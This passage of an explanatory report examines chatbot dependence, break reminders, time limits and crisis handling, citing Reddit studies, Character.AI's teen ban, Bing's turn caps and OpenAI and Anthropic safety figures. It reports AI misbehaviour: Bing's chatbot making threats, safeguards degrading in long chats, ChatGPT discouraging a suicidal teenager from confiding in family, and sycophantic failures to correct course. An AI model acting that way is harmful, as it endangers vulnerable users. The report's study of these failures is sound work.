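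Showing whether heavy chatting displaces time with other people would require an experiment that varies the amount of use. The trial by Fang and colleagues left that amount largely to the participants. Researchers could instead recruit people who already chat for two hours a day and ask a random half to cut down to thirty minutes for several months. If chatting displaces company, that half should start to see more of other people rather than fill the time with something else, such as videos. To test whether loneliness leads people to chat more, researchers could offer a random half of lonely users regular company, such as a weekly group, and see whether their chatting falls.

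Character.AI may have created a rough natural experiment in November 2025, when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Users just under 18 lost access, while otherwise similar users just over 18 kept it. Comparing the two groups' loneliness over the following months would give better evidence of cause and effect than any survey of volunteers. The study would have to run long enough for distress over the ban itself to fade, and some teenagers will have lied about their age.

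### What self-described addicts write on Reddit

Averages over hundreds of users can hide a few people in serious trouble. Two teams looked for such people on Reddit, a discussion site where users post under pseudonyms. Both compared their findings with six components of behavioural addiction set out by the psychologist Mark Griffiths.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of British Columbia, analysed 334 posts and comments in which people on 14 forums described their own addictive use. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), led from Drexel University, analysed 318 posts by 291 users of the Character.AI forum who appeared to be between 13 and 17.

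| Component | Meaning | British Columbia, share of 197 entries | Drexel, most common sign and its share of 318 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | 55% | Feeling attached to a character, 13.5% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | 32% | Frustration at being unable to stop, 18.9% |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 23% | Quitting and returning, 4.7% |
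| Withdrawal | Stopping brings on bad feelings | 19% | Anger or sadness about updates, 6.9% |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 14% | Using it to feel better, 4.1% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more for the same effect | Not found in the usual sense | Use that began innocently and grew, 4.1% |

The two columns aren't comparable. The British Columbia shares leave out entries that mentioned no symptom, and the Drexel team split four of the six components into several signs, more than one of which can appear in the same post.

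One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Another described spending every break at school on Character.AI and skipping classes for it. One person in the British Columbia sample reported repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app, and feeling chest pain when doing anything else.

Shen and colleagues sorted the cases into three types. The largest group (125 cases) became absorbed in role-play and invented worlds, 86 had become attached to a character as if to a friend or partner, and 13 couldn't stop asking questions. The last type shows that people can use chatbots compulsively without a companion app or any affection for the chatbot. As for tolerance, the team saw few signs that people needed more and more hours. More often, users opened several chats at once or brought the chatbot new kinds of problems, changes that a limit on daily minutes would miss.

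Some people also described what had helped them stop. Thirteen said that deleting the app or otherwise breaking the habit was helpful, and 15 said it was unhelpful. Role-players did better with a substitute such as writing, drawing or gaming, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. Seeing more of other people helped all four of the attached users who had tried it and none of the three role-players. These numbers are far too small to guide treatment, but they fit the idea that an interruption works better if the person has something else to turn to.

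The teenagers' posts describe both parts of Lea's experience. Twenty-four gave loneliness or isolation as a reason for starting, and 24 described losing relationships or becoming more isolated. One teenager went from occasional to daily use while sinking into depression. Another stopped answering the friend who had introduced them to the app. In 18 posts, use faded once the writer had new friends, a partner or other things to do, which suggests an unmet need had been driving their use.

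### Why the posts can't give a prevalence

Neither study can show how common such trouble is, because both selected posts that were likely to describe it. The Drexel team searched for posts containing words such as "addict", "obsess" and "craving", and the British Columbia team kept only entries in which people reported a problem of their own.

Dividing by the size of the forum doesn't show how common these problems are among teenagers. The forum had over 2.5 million members, so 291 teenagers are about one in 8,600. But the 291 excludes everyone who had a problem and didn't write about it, or wrote about it without revealing their age. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that people who don't reflect on their use may never post. The membership count also includes adults and people who joined the forum and never came back.

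The Drexel team also applied some categories loosely. It counted a post as conflict if the writer merely asked whether their use was normal (27 posts), and as withdrawal if the writer was upset by an update that restricted the characters. Some of those teenagers grieved for a character as if for a person, but being upset by such a change is not necessarily withdrawal, since people also complain bitterly when a favourite television series changes its cast.

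### Whether chatbot addiction exists

Shen and colleagues regard their findings as evidence that chatbot addiction is real, and as a reply to critics who argued in 2025 that people are not becoming "AIholic". Those critics found too little evidence that heavy users suffer harm or can't function. The Reddit accounts include examples of both, but they are self-reported, and no clinician checked them.

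Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour an addiction framework. They argue that intensive use could interact with an existing vulnerability to psychosis, much as a drug might, but without intoxication. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations, so this is more a hypothesis than a tested finding.

A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* is more sceptical. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none establishes true attachment or a distinct addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

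The reviewers define both attachment and problematic use strictly. Psychological attachment has four parts: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Liking a chatbot and talking to it daily doesn't qualify. The steering trials measured sadness at separation, which covers only the last part. Use is problematic when someone loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite conflict and real harm, so seeking reassurance from a chatbot after a bad day doesn't count.

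Shen and colleagues looked for each component of addiction separately and included an entry in the symptom count if it mentioned any of them. This is a lower standard than the World Health Organization's for gaming disorder, which requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued use despite negative consequences, typically over twelve months. A Reddit post rarely contains enough information to establish all of that. The person who kept reinstalling the app probably comes close to meeting the WHO standard, but someone who only thinks about a story all day does not.

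Part of the disagreement comes from poor measurement. Many scales of "AI dependence" are questionnaires about social media or smartphones with the name of the technology changed, according to the scoping review of mental health harms. Some also mix emotional and practical dependence, so a programmer who can't finish her work without a chatbot may score like someone who can't get through an evening without one. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another 2026 review, cites a definition of generative AI addiction that combines excessive attachment with difficulty in stopping, two things that Impram and Szabo's team want to keep separate.

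The sceptical review also has weaknesses. Its team lost the records of the original search, had to reconstruct the set of studies, and doesn't claim that the set is complete. The review covers work up to 2025 and includes robots and scripted chatbots that have little in common with Character.AI. The 12 studies fail to demonstrate an addiction, but they don't rule one out, especially if few of them set out to look for lost control or lasting harm.

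Both sides would agree that a student who skips classes to chat, wants to stop and can't has a problem. They disagree more about whether it is a distinct disorder. In 22 of the role-play cases, the writers linked their chatbot use to maladaptive daydreaming, a habit of fantasizing so much that it disrupts daily life. Some had struggled with it long before they found a chatbot, and for them the technology may have made an old problem worse. To show a separate addiction, clinicians would have to interview heavy users, follow them for a year and find impairment that depression, loneliness or daydreaming doesn't already explain.

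Hours of use alone would not be enough for a diagnosis under either set of criteria. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* similarly notes that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or reliance on the chatbot as a central way of managing emotions.

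## Break reminders, time limits and chatbots that end conversations

OpenAI added a break reminder to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) shows a pop-up headed "Just checking in", with the text "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

Neither button mentions a break. The button for continuing is clear, but a user who wants to stop has to close the app or press a button that looks like a rating. A button labelled "Stop for tonight" would make it as easy to stop as to continue.

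OpenAI said that the reminders appear during long sessions and that it would keep adjusting when and how they show up. It didn't specify a number of minutes or messages, so outsiders can't tell whether Ana would have seen a reminder at nine, at half past ten or several times. Users can dismiss a reminder with one tap. Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns* compares the reminders to those in some Nintendo games, which also appear after a long stretch of play.

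### Why the reminder took months

The idea of break reminders came from the safety researchers who had worked with MIT on the 2025 usage studies. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one suggestion from the work was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. According to three employees, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The suggestion was set aside until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

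In March 2025, Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* recommended that chatbot companies follow social networks in regularly nudging people who spend several hours a day in their apps. OpenAI introduced its break reminder more than four months later.

The internal critics were right to question the evidence, since the month-long trial couldn't show how three-hour sessions affect people. But a pop-up that people can dismiss is easy to add and withdraw, so it needs less evidence than a hard limit would. OpenAI could also have shown it to a random half of users and measured the result, as it does with new models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an objection to the quality of the study, and don't report that anyone opposed the reminder because it might reduce usage.

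### Character.AI's one-hour notice

Character.AI announced its own notice in December 2024, eight months before OpenAI did. It appears after an hour, but reports differ on whether that means an hour on the platform (*Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits*), an hour of talking to a chatbot (TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*) or an hour-long session (Axios).

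For heavy users, it matters whether the timer counts each session or the day's total. Someone who chats for twenty minutes six times a day spends two hours with the characters, but would never see the notice if the timer counts sessions, because none lasts an hour. If it counts the day's total, the average user of September 2024, at 93 minutes a day, would have seen the notice almost daily, and people who see the same notice every day probably learn to close it without reading.

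Users could dismiss the notice by clicking a box. The company told Axios that teenagers would "eventually" lose that option, which would have made the reminder more like a forced pause. The company also gave under-18s less freedom to change the setting.

### Bing's limit on turns

Microsoft had imposed a much stricter limit in 2023, for a different reason. It had just added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recall that in extended conversations the chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and daily use at 50 turns. A turn is one message from the user and one reply. Microsoft explained on its Bing blog that very long chats could confuse the underlying model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

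After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the chatbot lost the earlier exchanges. Within days, on 21 February, Microsoft loosened the cap to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, saying that many users wanted longer chats back. By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day.

The cap protected users from a badly behaved model, and Microsoft raised it as it gained confidence in the model. Microsoft never claimed that people were chatting too much. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could also "degrade" in long conversations. A break reminder does little about that, because the whole history remains when a user presses "Keep chatting" or returns to the same conversation the next morning. Bing's forced restart removed the history, but users then had to explain everything again.

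### The end of open-ended chat for teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, their daily limit started at two hours and was due to shrink over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike Bing's cap, this limit was meant to reduce how much they used the chatbot.

Teenagers kept access to the rest of the platform, including what eSafety lists as videos, stories and streams with characters. On the day chat ended, the company launched Stories. A player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software generate one, and then chooses between branches of the plot. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* notes that players can replay a story for different outcomes. Teenagers could therefore spend as long on the platform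 as before, though without characters that respond to anything they type. Stories might be a useful substitute for role-players, since most of the self-described addicts on Reddit who had tried replacing role-play with writing or gaming said it helped.

The cut-off was probably more gradual than the announced date suggests. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a sworn declaration that the company filed in its bankruptcy case. In it, chief executive Colin Adams describes several months of restrictions, beginning in October 2025, that eventually removed access altogether. A gradual change is harder to study than a sudden one because teenagers stop using the product at different times and some have weeks to find another.

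Age limits also depend on knowing who is under 18. Character.ai introduced an age-check tool along with its ban. In October 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that any buyer would need effective age checks, citing 2.1 million US accounts whose holders said they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). That figure leaves out teenagers who falsely claimed to be adults. OpenAI has the same difficulty with ChatGPT's stricter mode for teenagers, which it tries to apply to young users automatically and began rolling out on 18 August 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*).

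### What happened to usage after the ban

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and about 12 million by its bankruptcy filing in October 2026. Over the same period, the average time per active user rose from about 80 minutes a day to about 120. Rijo points out that the declaration doesn't date either of its figures, so they may come from before the ban and don't establish that it drove off users and left the addicted ones.

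If they do date from after the ban, the ban can explain only part of the fall in users. Even if all 2.1 million declared minors in the United States had been active every month and then left, they would account for about a quarter of the 8 million lost users. Teenagers in other countries would add to that. But the company had also introduced advertising in mid-2025, and *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) describes attempts to save money by making the product worse.

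A higher average time per user doesn't mean that anyone chatted more. Suppose an app has ten users, five who spend 30 minutes a day and five who spend 130. The average is 80 minutes. If four of the light users leave, the average rises to about 113, although none of the remaining users spend any more time on the app.

The ban doesn't seem to have caused the bankruptcy. Monthly advertising income grew from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, a period that includes the whole phase-out. Subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million that August. Income might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting. Koebler reports that legal costs contributed to the failure, but that the company said the business was unsustainable even without them.

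The accounts also provide real figures to compare with the invented ones for what an interruption costs. Monthly revenue was $5.3 million and the operating loss was $8 million to $9 million, so monthly costs were about $14 million. Computing made up 45% of that, or more than $6 million, while advertising brought in only $2.5 million. An average minute of chat therefore cost more in computing than it earned in advertising, so an effective break reminder would have saved the company money as long as subscribers didn't cancel. This calculation is rough because some of the computing may have gone into training models rather than answering messages.

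### What happened to the teenagers

No published study appears to have followed teenagers through the ban to see whether they slept more, saw more of their friends or felt worse. When the ban took effect, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned parents that children might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had died. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she added that some suicidal behaviour had been associated with the abrupt loss of a chatbot. Her warning is a good reason to phase out access and tell parents in advance, but it doesn't show how many teenagers were distressed or for how long.

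In Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, researchers argue that the ban stopped creative play along with harmful use. They analysed 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds on Character.AI's Discord server, a chat community for its users, and found that 59% of the posters had created their own characters. One had written a saga the length of three books through chats. People who join a fan community are likely to be more creative than the average user, so the 59% doesn't describe teenagers on the platform generally. Some posters also used "comfort bots" to calm down or vent, and the ban took away that source of comfort.

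Adults may soon face the same loss. Character.AI will close if no suitable buyer comes forward, according to the company's notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Researchers could survey regular users before a closure and again one month and six months later to see what those users turned to. They would need to compare them with similar users of another app, since everyone on Character.AI would lose access at once.

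### Claude's option to close a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation, with the stated purpose of protecting the chatbot. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wanted an easy precaution in case they can be harmed. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a tendency to end abusive conversations when it could.

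Claude may end a chat if the user directly asks it to. It may also do so if the user persists in abuse or harmful requests, such as demands for sexual content involving minors, but only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but she can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to create a new branch. Anthropic expects that the vast majority of users will never encounter the feature. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the model kept chatting when a reporter tried to trigger the feature. One informal attempt can't establish how often it works, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's description of it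 as a last resort.

The announcement covers only Opus 4 and 4.1. A later eWeek article on the document that sets out Claude's values, *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*, treats the ability to end conversations as a feature of Claude in general. It is unclear which of Anthropic's current models have it.

None of this would help with dependence. People who are attached to a chatbot are usually kind to it, and Ana's messages about her break-up are neither abusive nor harmful. The more dependent she became, the less likely she would be to meet the first condition. If she became a danger to herself, Claude would keep the chat open under the exception, which concerns how to respond to a person in crisis. She could ask Claude to close the conversation, but she could then open a new one with a single click.

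The table shows what each tool would have done during Ana's evening from eight to eleven, assuming she sent her 120 messages at a steady pace and the tool applied to her.

| Tool | When it would first have stopped her | What she would have had to do to continue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reminder | Unknown | Tap once |
| Character.AI's notice | 9.00 pm | Click a box |
| Character.AI's two-hour limit for teenagers | 10.00 pm | Wait until the next day, or use another account or app |
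| Bing's cap, February 2023 | 8.07 pm, after 5 messages | Start a new topic every five messages, then wait until the next day after 50 |
| Bing's cap, June 2023 | 8.45 pm, after 30 messages | Start a new topic three times |
| Claude's ability to end chats | Never | Nothing |

### Pop-ups on slot machines

No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders in a chatbot change what people do. OpenAI presumably knows how often people press "Keep chatting", but it hasn't released the figure. Researchers have tested similar interruptions in gambling, social media and games, and the results give some idea of what to expect.

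Online slot machines offer the closest comparison to a very long chat, because the pop-up in the best-known study appeared only to people who had already played for a long time. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?*, compared 400,000 sessions from before an operator introduced a message with 400,000 from afterwards. The message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. About nine times as many players stopped at that point after the message was introduced, but almost nobody had stopped there before, so it still ended only about one in a hundred of the sessions that reached it.

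The wording made some difference. In a follow-up, Auer and Griffiths (2015) compared a plain message with one that also included information on how few people play for so long, a correction of a false belief about the chance of winning, and a suggestion that a break often helps. The share of players who stopped was 0.67% with the plain message and 1.39% with the longer one.

If ChatGPT's reminder had a similar effect, it would stop about one user in a hundred. Someone who stops at nine instead of eleven saves two hours, so the average saving would be

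0.01 × 120 minutes = 1.2 minutes per reminder.

Each further game is likely to cost a gambler money. Chatbot users don't have that reason to stop, so a reminder would have less effect on them. But a slot machine starts the next game within seconds, while a chat pauses whenever the user has to think of something to write, which gives them a natural point to leave. Nobody knows which difference matters more. Both studies also compared different sets of sessions without randomly assigning players to a message, though a ninefold change is hard to attribute to chance.

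A stronger interruption may increase the urge to continue. In *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski and colleagues, 2016), students played computer blackjack, and some then had a break of three or eight minutes. Craving to continue was higher after a break than without one, and highest after the longer break. The students had nothing else to do while they waited. If the chatbot stopped Ana at nine for eight minutes, she might call her sister, or she might stare at the screen until the chat reopened.

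### TikTok's daily limit

In March 2023 TikTok gave every account held by someone under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. Teenagers who reach the limit have to enter a passcode to keep watching, which the company said was meant to make continuing a deliberate choice. In TikTok's own tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%.

The figure comes from internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by Kentucky. National Public Radio and Kentucky Public Radio published it in October 2024 after finding that the state had not properly blacked out the passages. According to those passages, TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal. TikTok replied that the complaint took outdated documents out of context, but it didn't publish a different figure for the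 tool's effect.

The TikTok result is the best guide to how a dismissible daily prompt would work on a companion app, because TikTok's teenage users are much the same people as those who used Character.AI, and both companies let users override the prompt. It may slightly understate the effect on adults who use ChatGPT, some of whom would welcome a reminder that it is late. It may also overstate the effect on people who are attached to a character, since closing a video feed doesn't feel like leaving someone. The average drop of 1.5 minutes could mean that everyone watched slightly less, or that one teenager in 50 watched 75 minutes less.

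### China's limits on games

China has set the strictest mandatory time limits. From late 2019 it allowed minors to play online games for 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. From September 2021 it allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies enforce this by checking players' names and identity numbers.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) studied China's 2019 rules on children's playtime in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analysed more than 7 billion hours of playtime from over 2 billion accounts. After the rules took effect, an account was about 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week as before. The data didn't identify players' ages, so the far larger number of adults could have hidden a drop among children. Enforcement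 was also looser in those first months than it later became.

Figures for the 2021 rules look very different. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of time spent on its games in the country in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. This counts only players whom Tencent had identified as minors, so a child using a grandmother's account would be counted as an adult. The true fall was probably large, but smaller than the roughly 90% these figures imply.

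Chatbot companies have nothing like China's identity checks, so they should expect more teenagers to get around their limits. China's rules also apply to every online game, whereas a teenager who lost access to Character.AI in November 2025 could install a companion app with no limit the same evening. A limit at one company may therefore reduce teenagers' use of its app far more than it reduces their total time with chatbots.

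### A test that a developer could publish

Evidence from other products suggests that a dismissible reminder will shorten a few sessions and leave most unchanged. A developer could measure the effect in a month or two with the A/B tests it already runs.

The trial should randomly assign users to one of four groups when a reminder would first appear, after 60 minutes of a session. If only one user in a hundred ever chats for an hour, comparing all users would dilute the effect a hundredfold. The first group would see nothing, though the software would record the time. The second would see the current pop-up. The third would see one that states how long the session has lasted and has a clear button for stopping, and the fourth would have to wait ten minutes before writing again. Each person would stay in the same group for the whole trial. The trial would exclude conversations with signs of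 a crisis, since they need a different response.

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Minutes from the trigger to the end of the session | Whether the interruption shortens the chat |
| Total use over the next day and month | Whether people simply come back later |
| Day-30 retention and subscription renewals | What the interruption costs the company |
| Use of other chatbots, from a survey | Whether people move elsewhere |
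| Sleep, loneliness and time with other people after one and three months | Whether a shorter chat does them any good |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

people in each, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, σ² is p × (1 − p). If 10% of people would end their session within ten minutes anyway, and the company wants to detect a rise to 11%, each group needs

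16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 14,400 people.

OpenAI could easily recruit that many ChatGPT users. Effects on wellbeing are much harder to detect, because a reminder can help only those who act on it. Suppose that 5% of people take breaks they would not otherwise have taken, and that these breaks improve their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations. The average improvement across the group is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 standard deviations, and each group needs about 71,000 people who answer the survey. A smaller trial would probably find no difference, and the company might wrongly conclude that breaks don't help when hardly anyone had taken one. The group with the ten-minute wait is useful here because far more of its members would stop.

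The company should file its plan in advance and publish both the trigger and the share of people who press each button. It should also report results separately for the heaviest users and for those its software flags as emotionally reliant, because an overall average could hide a benefit to either group.

Some people at the company may object to withholding a safety feature from one group of users, and some places already require reminders by law. The developer could instead vary the timing, showing the pop-up to a random half of users after 45 minutes and to the rest after 90. Everyone who chats for long enough would get a reminder, and any difference between the two halves from minute 45 to minute 90 would be due to the pop-up.

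## Redirecting a distressed user without ending the chat

A pop-up about the time is a poor response to someone in distress. Suppose Ana writes, "I can't do this any more." She may mean the relationship, the conversation or her life. To respond without closing the chat, the app has to detect the message, assess its seriousness and change what the chatbot writes next. It may also have to put her in touch with a person, and account for this conversation if she opens a new chat the next day.

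### From a worrying message to human help

OpenAI has described its approach in several posts since August 2025. Software flags possible signs of danger in conversations, based on OpenAI's written guides to warning signs. Ana's sentence doesn't clearly fit a description of reliance or of suicidal intent, and many real messages are probably just as ambiguous.

Any such software has to trade missed cases against false alarms. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a design in which a general-purpose language model reads the whole dialogue so far and judges five times whether it shows signs of a one-sided bond. The system then combines the five verdicts using one of three thresholds. In tests on 30 dialogues written by Claude, it could pick up signs from either side, sometimes in the user's first message. Scripted dialogues are probably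 easier to classify than a conversation like Ana's.

To see how much the threshold matters, suppose the five verdicts are independent and each flags 80% of the chats that show reliance and 5% of those that don't. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Verdicts needed to raise an alarm | Reliant chats caught | False alarms per million other chats |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | Fewer than one |
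| At least three | 94% | About 1,200 |
| At least one | 99.97% | About 226,000 |

In practice the same model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so five verdicts would help less than this.

Once the software has flagged a message, the chatbot's reply can change. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer them towards help. The post also describes a case that ChatGPT could still miss, in which a user who hasn't slept for two nights cheerfully says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. Responding with playful curiosity could reinforce the idea, so OpenAI planned an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

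By October 2025, OpenAI was switching sensitive conversations to a safer model, which lets it apply its best safeguards even to people who have chosen an older model. The switch may also change the chatbot's tone while the user is upset, and someone who likes the older model for its warmth would probably notice.

The next step is to direct the user to human help. ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and an international directory elsewhere. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers could alert the police to an imminent threat against other people, but that it did not report cases of self-harm to them, to respect users' privacy.

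Since May 2026, a user can also nominate one adult friend or relative in advance, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. The nominee has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no extracts from the chat.

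Trusted Contact helps only people who signed up before the crisis. An isolated user may have nobody to name, and an hour is a long wait in an emergency, so ChatGPT still recommends crisis lines and emergency services. But unlike a chatbot, the contact can help in person, for example by staying the night at the user's flat.

OpenAI uses "safety summaries" for follow-up. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If Ana had talked about suicide on Monday and asked a question on Tuesday that sounded harmless by itself, the note would help ChatGPT connect the two.

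Trusted Contact and the summaries are both meant for acute danger. A user who is not suicidal but has stopped seeing her friends because she prefers ChatGPT would get a different kind of reply and perhaps a break reminder, but her trusted contact would not be notified.

### OpenAI's figures for emotional reliance

OpenAI reported in an October 2025 post that an update to GPT-5 greatly improved its replies to users who showed signs of emotional reliance.

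| Conversations | Earlier model | Who graded the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ordinary use | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Not specified | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Difficult cases, 507 replies | GPT-4o | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| More than 1,000 difficult test cases | Previous GPT-5 | Software | 97% of replies acceptable, up from 50% |

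In the last row, unacceptable replies fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. The clinicians found a reduction less than half that size, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse on emotional reliance than the first GPT-5. Their cases may have been harder, or the software may have graded more leniently. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and measure its progress, so the software's scores may partly reflect how closely replies follow the guides' wording.

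The clinicians didn't always agree with each other. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict on a reply in 71% to 77% of cases. Some agreement would happen by chance, and statisticians correct for this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Take an observed agreement of 74%. If the clinicians approved of half the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be 0.48, which is moderate. If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and κ only 0.19. OpenAI's post doesn't give the approval rate, so the figures leave open how far experts share an idea of a good reply.

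All these results come from OpenAI, which chose the cases and wrote the standard. In a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, Steven Adler, who led safety projects at the company until late 2024, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. OpenAI also graded only the replies, not what users did next, so a reply that encourages Ana to call her sister counts as a success whether or not she calls.

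Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the 2025 trial also tested GPT-5. The lab found the model much better in simulated mental health crises, but it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figures, and OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's default model. The weakness is unsurprising, because a user who writes that she can't stop chatting needs a short answer and a reason to leave, while chatbots usually show concern by asking more questions.

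### Why long chats are harder

Signs of trouble may show only over many messages. A single question about a new theory of physics or a single remark about sleeping badly is harmless, but a user who over three weeks stops sleeping, stops mentioning other people and becomes certain that the theory will save the world is probably ill. Morrin et al. (2026) argue in *JMIR Mental Health* that mental health risk in chatbot use develops over time. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5 in October 2025, praised its advice on particular conditions but told the New York Times that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable.

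OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. In its example, ChatGPT correctly recommends a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its rules. An early referral offers little protection if a later reply undoes it. ChatGPT repeatedly suggested a hotline to Adam Raine while discouraging him from confiding in his family. In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI over his death.

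Part of the problem is that a long chat gives a model more chances to go wrong. Anthropic published test results in December 2025 that allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86% of longer test conversations. If each reply were an independent test with a 98.6% chance of success, eleven in a row would all succeed with probability

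0.986¹¹ ≈ 0.86,

so a chat of that length could produce the lower score without any weakening. But the same calculation for the older Opus 4.1, which scored 97.2% on single messages, predicts 73%, and it managed only 56%. Either the older model did get worse as the chat went on, or the longer tests asked for skills that the single messages didn't, such as offering resources without being overbearing.

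Models also tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude real conversations that older models had handled, some of them badly, and asking it to continue as if the earlier replies were its own. In conversations about suicide and mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In a broader set chosen to test flattery, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time. Anthropic hadn't selected that set for bad replies, so some of the chats may have needed no correction, but it still saw room for improvement and attributed the result to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive.

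OpenAI's updates of May 2026 are meant to address the same problem. In its internal tests of long conversations where the risk became clear gradually, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points, so a 50% improvement on a starting rate of 40% could mean 60% or 90%. The safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT wary of a user for no reason in a later chat. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

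### Allan Brooks's million words

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, spent about 300 hours in May 2025 in a conversation with ChatGPT that ran to more than a million words. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness and became paranoid for around three weeks. The 300 hours average about 14 a day over three weeks, or ten a day over a month. Brooks gave the transcript to Adler, whose analysis shows several points at which ChatGPT could have changed course. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports what the chatbot did. The last column below is a reconstruction, based mostly on rules that OpenAI published later.

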